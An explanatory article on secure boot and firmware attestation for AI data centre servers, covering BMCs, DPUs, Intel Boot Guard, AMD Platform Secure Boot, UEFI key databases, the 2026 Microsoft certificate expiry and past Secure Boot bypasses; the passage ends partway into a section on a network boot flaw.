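# Secure boot and firmware attestation for servers, baseboard management controllers and network cards in AI data centres

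## The separate computers inside an AI server

Secure boot and firmware attestation establish which code runs on a computer from the moment it receives power. Firmware is the software that a chip keeps in its own flash memory. It starts the hardware and often keeps running alongside the operating system. In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the digital signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the check fails. In attestation, a device produces signed evidence of its identity and firmware state, and another machine checks that evidence. An AI data centre has to apply both techniques many times, because a server built around graphics processors (GPUs) contains several computers, each with its own firmware.

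*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists compromised firmware integrity among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges, and malicious code in it can survive both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks.

### One server, part by part

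NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a typical current AI server. Its user guide lists eight B300 GPUs, two Intel Xeon processors, eight ConnectX-8 network cards for traffic between servers, two BlueField-3 cards for the storage and management networks, and a management controller on a replaceable module (NVIDIA, 2025).

The host consists of the two Xeons and the operating system and workloads that run on them. Its start-up firmware follows UEFI, the standard for the code that starts a host and loads its operating system, and is stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, separate from the disks. The host starts only when someone switches it on, with the power button or remotely. An administrator logged in to the host's operating system can also update the server's other components, using commands in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*.

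The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that administrators use to manage a server. They reach it over its own network port, using an interface named Redfish or an older one named IPMI. *Lights Out*, Moore's survey of BMC security, describes a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash, Linux system and user accounts, which runs whenever the server has mains power. On the front panel of the DGX B300, a slowly flashing power button means that the BMC has booted and the host is on standby. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the host will not boot and only the BMC is available. One login to a BMC gives control of the host's power, keyboard and screen, boot image and firmware. Some controllers can also read and write part of the host's memory without the host's operating system detecting it.

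A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor cores and operating system, which operators use to isolate and manage the host. The BlueField-3, for example, boots its own UEFI firmware and has its own BMC, like the server around it. In the procedure NVIDIA documents, operators update the BMC's firmware through a separate management port. In NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, a description of open-source software for running rented servers, the DPU keeps customers' networks apart, and the operator configures it independently of whatever runs on the host. The DPU also answers the host's DHCP requests, through which the host obtains its network address and, when it boots over the network, often the location of its boot image. This arrangement assumes that the host cannot tamper with the card. By default, however, NVIDIA treats the host as trusted, and the operator has to disable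 an access path named RShim to protect the card from the host.

The GPUs sit on a separate tray with the switches that link them, the ConnectX-8 cards and another management controller. Each GPU has its own start-up firmware. The ConnectX-8 cards connect directly to the GPUs, so training data and partial results can travel between servers without passing through the host processor. Anyone who controls a card's firmware is in a position to intercept that traffic. New firmware for this tray takes effect after a cold restart of the system.

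Smaller parts of the server also have their own firmware. The component list in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries, including the drives, the power supplies, a Broadcom PCIe switch, several programmable logic chips and the external chips that check the firmware of the BMC and the host. To activate new firmware on the logic chips and the checking chips, an operator has to cut mains power to the whole server, which suggests that these chips stay powered whenever it is plugged in. Updating the motherboard tray from the previous release takes about 1 hour 49 minutes one component at a time, or 35 minutes in parallel. That time adds up across thousands of servers, which is a reason to expect mixed firmware versions in a large fleet.

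### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. If the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

A digital signature adds a pair of keys. The maker of a firmware file F computes its hash H(F) and uses a private key to produce a signature s = Sign(private key, H(F)). Anyone with the matching public key can compute Verify(public key, H(F), s), which succeeds only if F is unchanged and s was produced with the private key. Success shows who approved the code, but not that the code is free of flaws or is the newest version.

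The checking device also needs a reason to trust the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party, such as a manufacturer or an individual GPU. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on until the chain reaches a root certificate that the checking device already holds.

Nothing earlier can check the component that makes the first check, so engineers have to assume it works correctly. They call it the root of trust, and every later check depends on it. It is commonly start-up code that nobody can rewrite, plus a key or the hash of a key fixed in the chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data centre hardware, requires secure boot to authenticate changeable firmware against a hardware-protected reference. Its principles also rule out designs that an attacker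 could defeat through changeable code or by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

Measured boot uses the same hashes to record what the machine boots. Each stage records a hash of the next stage before running it, but doesn't block anything. On many servers the record goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that stores boot measurements and signs reports of them. A separate machine then decides whether the measurements are acceptable. The Open Compute Project notes that this normally happens after the code has run. Measured boot alone would therefore let a malicious bootloader start, but if the design is sound, the bootloader cannot erase the hash that the previous stage took of it. Secure boot prevents an unapproved bootloader from starting, but on its own it gives nobody outside the machine evidence that the check took place or of which validly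 signed version passed it. Many servers use both secure boot and measured boot.

### The roles in attestation

An administrator who queries a device for its firmware version gets the answer from the same firmware that is under suspicion, so the answer may be false. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021 on HPE's management controllers. It simulated firmware upgrades and remained installed.

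Attestation replaces the self-reported version with measurements that a more trustworthy part of the device has taken and signed. Suppose that an AI company rents GPU servers and stores a model on them in encrypted form. A key server under the company's own control should release the decryption key only to a machine with approved firmware. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, discuss a similar case and supply the usual names for the parties:

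- The GPU server is the attester, which produces the evidence.
- The verifier is the machine that appraises the evidence against a policy.
- The key server is the relying party. It receives the verifier's result and applies its own rule about when to release the key.
- An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can measure its firmware and sign the evidence securely.
- A reference value provider, often the same manufacturer, supplies reference values, the measurements that the verifier should expect from approved firmware.

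The GPU server can send its evidence to the verifier, receive a signed result and pass that result to the key server. Alternatively, it can send the evidence to the key server, which forwards it to the verifier. In both cases, the key server must already hold a key to authenticate the verifier, and the verifier needs one to authenticate the endorser. If the verifier is unreachable, a healthy server that needs a new result cannot get a decryption key.

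In practice, a GPU server contains several attesters. Birkholz and colleagues use the term composite device for equipment whose trustworthiness depends on the appraisal of all its parts. Their example is a large router in which a main module collects evidence from the other modules and passes it on. A server needs the same treatment because evidence about the host's UEFI firmware does not show what the BMC is running, and a verifier cannot assess the DPU without evidence from it.

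One company can also fill several roles. NVIDIA states in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* that it acts as both endorser and reference value provider for its networking products. A customer may build an independent verifier for these cards, but that verifier still relies on NVIDIA to vouch that a card is genuine and to supply the list of expected firmware measurements.

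### Where an attacker can stand

The value of each check depends on where the attacker starts. Someone on the management network can send traffic to a BMC but needs a password or a flaw in the controller's software to get further. Operators are supposed to keep this network off the internet, but many do not. In a 2026 scan, Moore identified 83,659 BMCs on public addresses, excluding about 28,000 decoys. Of the machines in the scan that answered IPMI, 24,129 would give a password hash to anyone who requested one, and an attacker could then try to guess the password offline.

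An attacker with administrator rights on the host, gained either by breaking in or legitimately by renting the whole machine, can also reach the BMC through the server's internal connections. On the controllers that Moore examined, some of these connections accept commands without a BMC password.

A component inside the chassis can also attack the BMC. The BMC queries network cards, GPUs and power supplies over an internal management bus and interprets their replies. Moore found that it accepted replies from any device on this bus without authenticating the device, and that some of the code for reading the replies could overrun its memory. A counterfeit part, a second-hand part or a genuine network card with compromised firmware would give an attacker access to the bus.

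Supply-chain attackers tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre. Guo and Tomlinson warn of states and others who plant backdoors in servers, accelerators and networking equipment, and they argue that intense demand for AI hardware has left its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. Signature checks help against firmware swapped in transit, but do much less against an attacker who has gained access to the manufacturer's signing process, because the malicious firmware then carries a valid signature.

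The remaining kind of attacker is a previous tenant. A customer who rents a bare-metal server, meaning the whole physical machine with no virtualisation layer, may be able to write to flash memory that the next customer will depend on. Guo and Tomlinson name this kind of rental, along with a successful attack on the BMC, as the circumstances in which UEFI attacks become feasible in an AI data centre.

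### What is at stake, and what security frameworks ask

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the obvious target. They have to be unencrypted in memory while a GPU computes with them, and firmware helps control who can read that memory. Attackers can also disrupt training runs, which can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the failure of a single server can set off a cascade that halts a run, so an attacker who can switch servers off through their BMCs can do expensive damage without stealing anything. Isolation between customers is harder to arrange because tenants, model owners and the data centre's operator each have reasons to distrust the other two.

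Most current frameworks for AI developers derive from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels. A later RAND report extends the scheme to algorithmic insights (the research knowledge behind a model) and lists 44 attack vectors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest level, with hardware security as one of its five parts.

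The most specific firmware demands come from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. They plan for an adversary equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. For accelerators that handle protected models, they require:

- boot verification that begins in a hardware root of trust, with the measurements kept for attestation;
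- rejection of any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even when the attacker fully controls the host;
- signature checks on all code that runs on the accelerator, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations;
- tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance, to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware, produce valid attestations and keep the host out of protected memory.

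They reason that firmware implements all the other protections, so an attacker who can modify it can turn them off, including memory isolation and attestation. They also concede that current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the host's processor, so the accelerator does not control them by itself.

Thiergart and colleagues leave boot verification outside the accelerator to existing frameworks such as CNSSI 1253 (the US rules for national security systems), which call for verification on every component that supports it. The BMC and the DPU therefore have no tailored requirements, even though a BMC can replace firmware and choose what the host boots. Guo and Tomlinson identify the BMC and UEFI as threats, but recommend hardware roots of trust only in general terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's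 *Data Center Security Standards for AI* is more direct about the management network, recommending that operators give it the highest protection tier, harden access to BMCs and vet their firmware suppliers.

Hardware buyers can also take requirements from the Open Compute Project, which has run a programme of independent firmware audits since 2023 and added security requirements for specific types of device in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. The European standards body ETSI has published a specification for AI computing platforms that includes support for secure boot, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Guo and Tomlinson nonetheless judged in July 2026 that AI data centres lacked established standards. More are on the way. The programme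 for a workshop held by NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for Security Level 3 and on a US government framework for AI data centre security.

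## How the host processor verifies its boot code

After power-on, the host's processor fetches its first instructions from the UEFI flash chip on the motherboard. An attacker who rewrites that chip's contents controls everything that runs afterwards, including the code that checks signatures. The network company Cloudflare noted in a 2020 account of its own servers that a machine without further protection runs whatever UEFI firmware is on the chip. Intel and AMD make processors that can check the start of this firmware before running it.

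### Intel Boot Guard

Intel's mechanism, Boot Guard, is a chain of five checks. The online guide *Intel® Boot Guard* sets them out:

1. The processor's microcode (its built-in low-level control code) copies a small Intel program, the authenticated code module or ACM, from flash into protected memory. It checks Intel's signature on the ACM with a key whose hash Intel has placed inside the processor. If the check fails, the platform shuts down.
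2. The ACM reads the key manifest, a file in flash that the server's manufacturer has signed. It compares the hash of the manufacturer's public key with a hash that the manufacturer has burned into fuses in the chipset, then checks the signature.
3. The key manifest contains the hash of a second manufacturer key. With that key the ACM checks another file in flash, the boot policy manifest.
4. The boot policy manifest contains the expected hash of the initial boot block, the first part of the UEFI firmware. The ACM computes the actual hash, and if the two match it hands over control.
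5. The initial boot block checks the rest of the UEFI firmware against a hash or key inside the block itself. It doesn't load code that fails.

If a manifest or the initial boot block fails its check, the outcome depends on the Boot Guard profile, which the manufacturer also fuses. The machine shuts down under a strict profile but continues booting under a measurement-only profile.

The ACM verifies only the initial boot block because checking the whole image would take too long. Manufacturers choose how to verify the rest. They can use either a signature or a plain hash, according to *Additional Control Flows* from TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II (the main open-source implementation of UEFI). Platforms that combine Boot Guard with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology use the same two manifests and also record the initial boot block in the TPM, according to 9esec's *Hardware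 assisted root of trust mechanism and coreboot internals*.

Having two manifests lets the manufacturer replace its second key by shipping a new key manifest in a firmware update. The first key is permanent, and a presentation at UEFI DevCon (2025) gave this as the reason current devices are still vulnerable to a key leak from years ago.

### AMD Platform Secure Boot

On AMD processors, a separate Arm core inside the chip, the Platform Security Processor, performs the first check. It starts before the x86 cores that will run the operating system. IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) describes the order of its checks. The Arm core reads AMD's root signing key from flash and checks it against a hash built into the chip. It uses the root key to check the manufacturer's firmware signing key, and the manufacturer's key to check the first part of the UEFI firmware. It lets the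 x86 cores start only if every check passes.

AMD's fuses hold numbers that identify the manufacturer and the model, while Intel's hold a hash of the manufacturer's key. AMD certifies each manufacturer's signing key and includes the same numbers in the certificate. The fuses also record a revision number for the key, so a manufacturer can retire an old key. The fuses are in the processor package, as 3mdeb's *But can it run coreboot* (2024) points out, so a fused processor remains tied to one manufacturer's firmware even on another board.

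Cloudflare tested Platform Secure Boot on its AMD EPYC servers. Its engineers installed a signed firmware image, enabled the feature and then put back an older, unsigned image, as an intruder might. After the reboot, the machine looked as if it had no power. The engineers recovered it by writing the signed image again through the BMC. The result suggests that an attacker who controls only the BMC can stop such a host from starting but cannot make it run unsigned firmware.

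At the time, Cloudflare could not obtain signed evidence that the check was active. It added the suffix "-sig" to the firmware's version string so that its monitoring system could distinguish signed images. This helps with inventory, but the version is self-reported, so it proves little if the machine is compromised.

Buyers also cannot assume that the feature is on. IOActive found it disabled on almost all the AMD machines it tested. Those were laptops, so the rate is weak evidence about servers, but Cloudflare also had to enable it on machines it already owned. On a Lenovo ThinkPad with the feature enabled, IOActive found a gap in the step after AMD's check. Lenovo's firmware verified its later parts against a list of hashes that left out one section, so an attacker able to write to the flash could have changed the code there. Lenovo has since published updates.

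### UEFI Secure Boot and its four key databases

Once the UEFI firmware is running, it has to load code from outside its own flash image, including the boot loader and option ROMs, which are small drivers stored on add-in cards. On Cloudflare's servers, for example, the code that starts a network boot is usually stored on the network card. UEFI Secure Boot uses four databases in the motherboard's non-volatile memory to determine which of these programs may run.

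| Database | Contents | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate, normally the server manufacturer's | The holder of the PK's private key, or someone with access to the firmware's setup menu |
| Key exchange key (KEK) | One or more certificates, normally from the manufacturer and Microsoft | The holder of the PK's private key |
| Allow list (db) | Certificates and hashes of code that may run | The holder of the private key for any KEK certificate or for the PK |
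| Revocation list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes of code that must not run | The holder of the private key for any KEK certificate or for the PK |

The PK and the KEK only authorise changes to the lists. The firmware checks a program against dbx first and then db, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) explains in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). A program matches a list if the list contains its hash or a certificate that validates its signature. The firmware blocks any program that matches dbx, even if it also matches db, and any program that matches neither list.

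A server can sometimes still boot after its firmware blocks a program. In NSA's example, a machine whose firmware rejects a RAID controller's option ROM can still boot from a disk on another controller. By the same logic, a server whose firmware rejects a network card's option ROM could start from its local disk but might be unable to boot through that card. NSA also warns that the checks vary in thoroughness. In fast-boot modes, some firmware skips checking programs that have not changed or that it uses frequently.

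### From the shim to the kernel

On most Linux servers, the first program that the firmware loads from disk is the shim, a small boot loader that Microsoft has signed. Each Linux distribution builds its own boot loader and kernel and updates them often, and sending every build to Microsoft would be slow. The distribution instead embeds its own certificate in the shim and has Microsoft sign the result once. ESET, a security company, described the sequence in July 2026:

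- The firmware checks the shim against a Microsoft certificate in db. If the check fails, the firmware reports a security violation and does not run the shim.
- The shim checks the main boot loader, usually GRUB 2, against the distribution's embedded certificate.
- GRUB 2 checks the kernel against the same certificate.

According to Red Hat, which maintains a widely used server distribution, the boot stops if GRUB 2 or the kernel lacks a valid signature. Once running, the kernel can be configured to apply a similar check to the modules it loads.

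The shim checks GRUB 2 against its embedded certificate, so mismatched updates can leave a server unable to boot. In a bug report, Red Hat's *[grub2] Prevent unbootable setups with shims without CA8*, an engineer explains that Red Hat had begun signing GRUB 2 under a newer certificate, which some older shims do not contain.

A server's owner can add more certificates, called machine owner keys, without changing db. The shim stores them in variables accessible only during boot. With Secure Boot enabled, an administrator needs physical access to the machine to change them, which is practical for a workstation but less so for thousands of servers.

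### One boot loader, accepted and then revoked

The shim from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2 shows how acceptance and revocation work. Microsoft signed this shim, version 0.9, under the Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA 2011 certificate. On a server with that certificate in db, the firmware computed the shim's hash, which begins 7B2A3F5C, and found no match in dbx. It then traced the signature to the certificate in db and ran the shim.

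In February 2026 ESET reported this shim and ten others to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. The Red Hat shim's revocation check and signature check read the length of a signature from different places, so an attacker could alter the next boot loader to hide a revoked certificate from the revocation check and still pass the signature check. Shim developers had corrected this error about ten years earlier, but nobody had revoked the old binary. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore copy it onto any machine that trusted the Microsoft certificate, whatever its operating system.

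Microsoft published the revocation on 9 June 2026. A KEK holder, in this case Microsoft, signs the dbx update, and the server's firmware checks that signature before adding the new hashes. At the next boot, the firmware finds 7B2A3F5C… in dbx and blocks the shim, even though Microsoft's signature on it is still valid.

A server that still depends on the revoked shim will therefore fail to start. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* advises administrators to update boot loaders and db first, then apply the dbx update, and to test both before a broad rollout.

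Revoking programs one hash at a time also uses up scarce memory. The response to BootHole, a 2020 flaw in GRUB 2, added 150 hashes and three certificates to dbx and took up 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available, according to figures ESET quotes from Red Hat's boot loader team. Shim developers then introduced Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which gives each component a generation number. The shim won't load a component whose number is below a stored minimum, so raising that minimum can revoke every older build. Shims before version 15.3 don't support SBAT, so the 2026 revocations still had to go into dbx as hashes.

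### Microsoft's certificates and the 2026 expiry

Manufacturers ship most servers with Microsoft's certificates in the KEK and db, so that customers can install any mainstream operating system without changing the firmware settings. Microsoft signs Windows under one certificate and third-party code, including shims and option ROMs, under another. Shims first go through a public security review. Even an operator that runs only Linux therefore depends by default on Microsoft's decisions about what to sign and revoke.

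The original certificates date from 2011 and have expiry dates between June and October 2026. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists the replacements:

| 2011 certificate | Expiry date | 2023 replacement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 | Signs updates to db and dbx |
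| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 | Signs shims and other outside boot loaders |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 | Signs option ROMs |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | Windows UEFI CA 2023 | Signs the Windows boot loader |

Firmware ignores expiry dates on signing certificates because it has no reliable way to verify the date at start-up, according to CIQ's *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June*. Existing servers therefore still boot after a certificate expires, but firmware also continues to accept vulnerable shims until someone revokes them.

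Microsoft can no longer sign new code under the expired certificates. A server without the 2023 certificates in db will reject a shim that carries only the new signature. If that shim fixes a security flaw, Red Hat says a server that cannot take the new certificate can only keep the vulnerable shim or disable Secure Boot. AlmaLinux also warns in *UEFI Secure Boot* that a server without the 2023 KEK may be unable to receive future revocations through dbx updates.

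Linux distributions have eased the transition by shipping shims with both signatures, which boot if db contains either certificate. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* lists such shims for all supported releases of versions 8, 9 and 10 on x86 servers, and Lukoshko (2026), in *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired*, reports the same for AlmaLinux. On Arm servers, both distributions use a shim with only the 2023 signature, so db must already contain the 2023 certificate for the shim to boot with Secure Boot enabled.

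Windows PCs can receive the 2023 certificates through monthly updates, but administrators of Windows Server have to start the process themselves (RoySasabe, 2026, *Windows Server Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026*). Hardware that Microsoft has certified for Windows Server 2025 already includes the certificates. On Linux, administrators can install them with the update tool fwupd if the hardware maker offers an update. Red Hat warns that some HP and Fujitsu machines failed to boot after a standalone db update and need new firmware first. A db update also changes a TPM measurement called PCR 7, which can interrupt automatic disk unlocking or attestation unless administrators prepare for it.

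Microsoft can sign a db update with its existing KEK, but only the PK's holder, normally the server manufacturer, can authorise a new KEK. If the manufacturer has not supplied a signed KEK update, Windows logs an error and the process stalls. Administrators commenting on the playbook reported similar problems with virtual machines on VMware and Hyper-V.

There is no public figure for how many servers have the new certificates. In a June 2026 message reposted by the company itelio, Microsoft wrote that many organisations had updated their PCs, servers and virtual machines, but it gave no number. In July it blocked the update on some older PCs because of failures, according to *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026). Microsoft has confirmed that administrators can still install the certificates after the expiry dates. Older servers whose manufacturers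 no longer issue firmware updates are the least likely to get the new certificates.

### Enrolling the operator's own keys

An operator can replace these defaults with its own keys, as Cloudflare did on the servers described above. Cloudflare holds the PK itself, and its db contains the hashes of all its option ROMs and a public key for checking its boot loader and kernel. Without a Microsoft certificate in db, such a server would have rejected the eleven vulnerable shims before anyone revoked them.

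The process begins in the firmware's setup menu. Tyan's *Key Management* describes an option on the company's server boards that deletes all the Secure Boot databases and puts the machine into setup mode, after which the operator can load a PK from a file. *Enroll Efi Image*, another Tyan manual page on ManualsLib, covers adding a single program's hash to db and removing Microsoft's certificate for third-party code. The firmware doesn't enforce Secure Boot in setup mode, so an operator has to confirm that each machine has left it.

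NSA has long preferred customising Secure Boot to turning it off. In 2020 it advised administrators with compatibility problems to customise the feature, and said they might then have to sign their own boot programs and drivers (quoted in Vumetric's *NSA Publishes Guidance on UEFI Secure Boot Customization*, 2020). Its December 2025 guidance still offers customisation to organisations that want tighter control, but says most owners find Microsoft's defaults sufficient and treats a manufacturer's PK and Microsoft's certificates as the normal configuration.

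The drawbacks are mostly operational. The operator has to protect its private keys and sign every new boot loader and kernel. If db lists option ROMs by hash, as Cloudflare's does, a firmware update that changes an option ROM requires a new db entry. The DGX B300 has ten network cards, so this could become routine work. NSA adds that giving each machine its own PK improves security, but then every KEK change needs a separate signature for each machine. Installing keys by hand may also require visiting each machine.

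Microsoft's separate option ROM certificate lets an operator trust Microsoft for option ROMs alone and sign its own boot loaders. However, cards with option ROMs signed under the 2011 certificate still need that certificate in db, where it also lets old shims run unless dbx blocks them. Red Hat advises customers not to remove the 2011 certificate for now, because the affected hardware would stop working properly.

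Custom keys also don't change the first check, in which the processor verifies the UEFI firmware with the key or identity that the manufacturer fused. Whoever administers the BMC may also be able to turn Secure Boot off. NVIDIA's *Hardware Prerequisites*, for its open-source server management software, calls for Secure Boot with a signed kernel and modules, and for a BMC that can toggle Secure Boot through Redfish. NSA therefore recommends that buyers test new machines on arrival to confirm that Secure Boot is on and enforcing, and to look for test certificates that a manufacturer has left in the databases. A working TPM or encrypted disk does not prove that Secure Boot is on, because both can operate with it disabled.

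## How host secure boot has been bypassed

Attackers and researchers have used a leaked signing key, a validly signed program with a flaw in it, or an unchecked path through the firmware to defeat UEFI Secure Boot without having to forge a signature. Most of these attacks require administrator rights on the host, which a bare-metal tenant already has. Secure Boot is meant to prevent even an intruder with those rights from installing code that starts before the operating system.

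Measured boot would have revealed some of these attacks to a remote verifier, depending on when the attacker gained control. The hash of a malicious or vulnerable program stays in the TPM until the next restart, but code that has taken over the firmware can omit later hashes or send the TPM hashes of approved programs that never ran.

### Test keys in shipped products

In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly described a failure it named PKfail. AMI, which supplies UEFI firmware to many manufacturers, had put a test platform key in its reference code. The name of the key's certificate included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and AMI expected each manufacturer to replace the key with its own before selling products, but many did not. In late 2022 someone published the private half of one test key in a public GitHub repository, in an encrypted file with a four-character password.

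Baran (2026) reports in *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers* that more than 200 device models were affected. Binarly's list for the leaked key included the large server manufacturer Supermicro, as well as Dell, Intel, Acer and Gigabyte. Several hundred other models contained different test keys, whose private halves were not known to have leaked.

An attacker with the leaked platform key and administrator rights could approve malicious code in db and delete revocations from dbx, and the firmware would accept both changes as properly signed.

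Firmware records the contents of all four databases in PCR 7 at each boot, so a verifier would notice a changed db. The test key is easier to miss because it was present when the machine left the factory, and an operator who takes reference values from new machines would record it as normal. Someone has to read the certificate names in the boot log to find it.

Manufacturers had to ship firmware with a new platform key. Operators could enrol their own key without waiting for the new firmware, but they then had to check the KEK, db and dbx for changes an attacker might already have made.

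### Signed programs that let unsigned code through

The publicly recorded vulnerability CVE-2024-7344 was in Reloader, a UEFI program that came with system recovery products from seven companies. ESET reported it in 2024 and described it publicly in January 2025. Microsoft had signed Reloader under the 2011 certificate for third-party code. UEFI firmware's standard functions for loading a program check its signature, but Reloader used its own loader, which read a program from a file and ran it without any check.

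An attacker with administrator rights could copy Reloader onto any machine that trusted the Microsoft certificate, as with the old Red Hat shim. The companies fixed their products, and Microsoft revoked the old binaries on 14 January 2025.

CVE-2025-3052, which Binarly published in June 2025, had the same precondition but a different cause. The vulnerable program was a firmware update tool from DT Research, a maker of rugged tablets. It read a value from a UEFI variable, a small named setting in the motherboard's non-volatile memory, and used it as a memory address to write to without checking it. An administrator can set many such variables from the operating system. An attacker could choose a value that made the tool overwrite the part of the firmware's memory that controls signature checks. Every program after that would load unchecked while Secure Boot still appeared to be on. Microsoft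 found the same flaw in 13 related programs and added 14 hashes to dbx.

In both cases measured boot would have recorded the vulnerable program before it did any damage. The hash of a recovery tool or a tablet maker's update utility is plainly out of place on a server that should start with a particular shim. The record of later programs is less reliable. Reloader's private loader bypassed the firmware's measurement routine as well as its signature check. EDK II uses the same hook for measurement and signature checking, so an attacker who disables it through the DT Research tool can also stop the firmware from measuring later programs.

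A verifier that checks only PCR 7 might miss either attack on a Linux server. That register records which certificate authorised each program, and the normal shim depends on the same Microsoft certificate.

Operators had to install the dbx updates on every machine. Fixing the two flaws did not require new UEFI firmware, because the vulnerable code was stored outside the motherboard's flash.

### Hydroph0bia and untrusted variables

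Revocation does not help when the mistake is in the manufacturer's own firmware. The researcher Nikolaj Schlej published one such flaw, Hydroph0bia (CVE-2025-4275), in June 2025. It affected firmware based on InsydeH2O, a UEFI product that Insyde sells to computer manufacturers and that is most common in laptops.

During a firmware update, one part of Insyde's code stored a certificate in a UEFI variable, and another part used it to verify the update program. Insyde intended this variable to exist only in memory and only during that start-up, but the code that read it did not check this. An attacker with administrator rights could create a permanent variable with the same name containing their own certificate, and the firmware would accept programs signed with the matching key. Schlej later showed that the flaw also undermined the check on firmware updates, which let an attacker write to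 the flash chip.

The attack did not change the four Secure Boot databases, so a verifier that compared only Secure Boot settings would probably have missed it. A verifier that also compared the hashes of boot programs should have detected an unfamiliar hash, at least until the attacker used the second flaw to change the firmware.

Insyde supplied corrected code to manufacturers, and each manufacturer had to build and release a firmware update for its own models before operators could install the fix.

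### Revocations that came late

BlackLotus, malware that ESET analysed in March 2023, could bypass Secure Boot even on a fully updated Windows 11 machine. It used a flaw in the Windows boot loader, CVE-2022-21894, that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Microsoft had not added the vulnerable boot loaders to dbx, so their signatures were still valid, and BlackLotus carried a copy of one to use on machines that had the fix.

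Microsoft held back from revoking the old boot loaders because a very large number of computers, recovery disks and installation images used them, and a sudden revocation would have left many of these unable to start. The protection it began to offer in May 2023 therefore came in stages that administrators had to start themselves. They add the 2023 Windows certificate to db, install a boot loader signed under it, and finally put the 2011 Windows certificate in dbx. Administrators cannot undo the last stage on a machine that keeps Secure Boot enabled, so they have to replace old installation and recovery media first.

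A published revocation also protects only the machines that have installed it. Measured boot records the contents of dbx in PCR 7, so a verifier can identify servers that have missed an update and refuse to give them secrets, even if they have not been attacked. The verifier could also have detected BlackLotus from the hash of the old boot loader, provided its reference values no longer included that version.

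### Kernels and shells outside the checked path

CVE-2025-2296, a flaw in EDK II that TianoCore published in December 2025, allowed a kernel that had failed its signature check to run even with Secure Boot on. It affected direct boot, in which a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, hands a Linux kernel directly to a virtual machine's firmware, with no boot loader on a disk. If the kernel failed the check, the firmware fell back, for compatibility, to an older loader that did not verify signatures.

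OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2296* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10. The description in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2296* refers to local access, but the score is based on an attacker on the network with high privileges. In practice the attacker has to control which kernel the hypervisor supplies, so the flaw is most serious for a customer who relies on Secure Boot to protect against the operator of the physical machine.

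Measured boot gives such a customer limited help. The approved kernel's hash should be missing from the record, but in an ordinary virtual machine the hypervisor also provides the virtual TPM and could falsify its contents. Operators had to update the firmware package on the hypervisor and restart the virtual machines that used it to fix the flaw. Red Hat's security advisory *RHSA-2026:18465* (19 May 2026) announced an EDK II update for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 to fix an input-validation flaw whose description matches this one.

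Physical machines can have unchecked paths too. CERT/CC documented a 2026 case involving the UEFI shell, a command line built into some firmware. Anyone who reached the shell could read and write any physical memory and so bypass Secure Boot completely. One manufacturer tested AMI's patch by creating duplicate boot entries for the shell and confirming the firmware now removed all of them, which suggests the earlier code missed some. Insyde attributed the problem to code from TianoCore. The shell is part of the approved firmware, so its presence would look normal to a verifier, although the extra boot entry might show up if the firmware measures its boot settings. Operators again needed a firmware update from the manufacturer.

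### CVE-2026-97631 in the network boot code

The attacks above all begin with some control over the machine or its hypervisor, but exploiting CVE-2026-97631 takes only a well-timed network message. The flaw is in EDK II's driver for PXE, the standard way for a computer to load its operating system over the network. TianoCore rated its severity 9.5 out of 10 and credited Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google with finding it.

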